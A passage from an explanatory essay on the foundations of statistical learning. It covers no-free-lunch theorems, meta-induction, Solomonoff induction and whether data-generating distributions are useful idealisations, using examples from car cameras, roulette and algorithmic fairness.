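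The company picks the answers to check at random, so the calculation needs no data-generating distribution. The model must be unable to predict which answers the company will check. Even then, the result for March doesn't guarantee the same result for April, and checking one answer in a hundred will probably miss a failure that happens once in the month.

### No free lunch

David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published the first no-free-lunch theorems in the 1990s. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate them with a bowl of oatmeal. Each morning, someone guesses whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on earlier mornings. Over three mornings there are eight possible histories and 128 possible rules for guessing. Every rule, sensible or silly, has the same record across the eight histories:

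| Wrong guesses out of three | Number of histories |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 |

Every rule is wrong half the time, averaged over all histories. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. If so, choosing the classifier with the lowest error on held-out data is no better justified than choosing the one with the highest.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to averaging over all histories as equally probable, because this assumes that past mornings carry no information about future ones, and therefore that learning is impossible. They argue that Wolpert needs to justify this assumption and has not done so. They accept the weaker result that any rule that uses only data fails in some situation where another rule succeeds. The philosopher Hilary Putnam proved a version of this in 1963. For any computable prediction method, one can construct a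 sequence in which every term is the opposite of what the method predicts, and another program can predict that sequence perfectly. Solomonoff's mixture is exempt from the proof only because it is not computable.

According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, many standard algorithms are better understood as taking two inputs, the data and a chosen set of candidate hypotheses. Relative to that set, some methods are better than others. With enough i.i.d. data, choosing the classifier with the fewest training errors comes close to the best classifier in the set, and choosing the one with the most errors comes equally close to the worst. They acknowledge that this justification for minimizing training errors relies on i.i.d. sampling, which one can relax to stationarity "but not much beyond". The choice of candidates also needs a justification, which will rest on further assumptions.

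Sterkenburg and Grünwald don't think that all learning depends on a single assumption, such as the uniformity of nature. Every inference needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one. The car maker relies on particular beliefs about streets, seasons and cameras, which its engineers can investigate. The approach is harder to apply to deep learning, they note, because the line between the method and the set of candidates is unclear. A developer may be unable to state the assumptions built into a large neural network.

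The results that need no assumptions about the data hold even when there is nothing to learn. Suppose the outcomes are 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and 100 experts guess independently. The weighted forecaster will make 5,000 mistakes on average and the luckiest expert about 4,875, so the regret is about 125, below the limit of 152. Similarly, a classifier that is wrong on half the training set and half of everything else satisfies the finite-population theorem.

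In *guarantee is another word for assumption* (2019), a blog discussion among statisticians, one participant holds that every guarantee implies an assumption. Another answers that some guarantees come from "fancy counting arguments" and assume nothing about how the data arise. The second participant is right about the theorems, but anyone who uses one to make a decision about the future needs an assumption about how future data relate to the cases the theorem counts.

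The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has tried to supply that connection without circularity. His *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations* (2024) describes an argument in two steps. First, weighting methods of prediction by their past success is provably optimal. Second, ordinary induction has the best record so far, so it is reasonable to rely on it. Sterkenburg (2019), in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, objects that the optimality has to hold for a growing pool of methods, whereas the simplest regret bounds assume that the methods are fixed in advance. *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction* adds that non-convex losses are also a difficulty, and argues that the approach faces serious obstacles even if one grants the first step.

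The accounts differ in where they place the assumption:

| Account | What it assumes | What it guarantees | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| I.i.d. draws | One fixed distribution and independent examples | Test error is probably close to the risk under that distribution | Whether deployment has the same distribution |
| Finite population | A class with a small VC dimension | For most possible training sets, errors on the rest are similar | Whether the past is a typical training set |
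| Expert forecasting | Bounded, convex losses and a chosen set of experts | Total loss is close to the best expert's | Whether any expert is good |
| Solomonoff induction | A programming language and unlimited computation | Total loss is close to that of any short program | When the errors occur and how much damage they do |

The choice of programming language is an assumption because it determines which programs are short. A pattern that takes 100 bits to describe in one language may take thousands in another.

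### Distributions as useful idealisations

A data-generating distribution might be a harmless fiction, like the frictionless surfaces in physics calculations. Höltgen and Williamson accept this for stable settings such as dice, roulette wheels and computer-generated pseudo-random numbers. They argue that the odds in such games look objective because further information rarely changes them. Even here there are exceptions. In the early 1960s, Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a small device that predicted roulette well enough to beat the casino. Höltgen and Williamson also allow that many languages may be stable enough to make the assumption harmless, though dialects can cause problems. This is a large concession, since much of machine learning now concerns text, but it applies better to the patterns of a language than to the tasks people bring to a language model, which can change within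 months.

Bruno de Finetti, an Italian statistician, denied that objective probabilities exist but still used distributions to express a person's judgements. Someone who regards an endless series of yes-or-no outcomes as exchangeable judges that their order carries no information. In the 1930s de Finetti proved that such a person must assign probabilities exactly as if the outcomes were independent draws from one distribution with an unknown rate. Höltgen and Williamson think that methods based on exchangeability are open to much the same criticism as those based on distributions, since somebody still has to defend the judgement that the data are exchangeable.

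Their main objection to the idealisation is practical. If people have true probabilities, a model with a low average error seems close to them, and its designers' choices seem to need no further defence. Austria's public employment service defended a model for allocating job training against criticism by saying that its predictions followed "the real chances on the labour market as far as possible". Yet models with nearly the same average loss commonly differ by 20 to 40 percentage points in their predictions for an individual. The choice of inputs also matters, since in tests on three large datasets, leaving out a protected attribute such as gender reduced a measure of discrimination by 15% to 80% while hardly changing accuracy. Belief in individual risks can also draw attention away from better remedies. A study of a Wisconsin programme to prevent high school dropout found more promise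 in reducing differences between school districts than in identifying at-risk students within each school.

These examples show that people draw bad conclusions from the idea of a true distribution, but not that calculations with distributions go wrong. An analyst can write P, state which people and years it covers, and make no claim about anyone's real chances. Höltgen and Williamson themselves describe their alternative as leaving classical learning theory almost unchanged. If so, it makes little mathematical difference whether we give up distributions or keep them as a shorthand. The rare loan profile is an exception, because there the idealisation suggests a target that the bank should not aim for.

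Finite populations also have a drawback, since they require a definite set of future cases. A car maker deciding whether to sell in Norway has no such set, and its decision partly determines which photographs will exist. With a hypothetical distribution Q, its engineers can work out, before any photographs are taken, what the error rate would be if half were taken at night.
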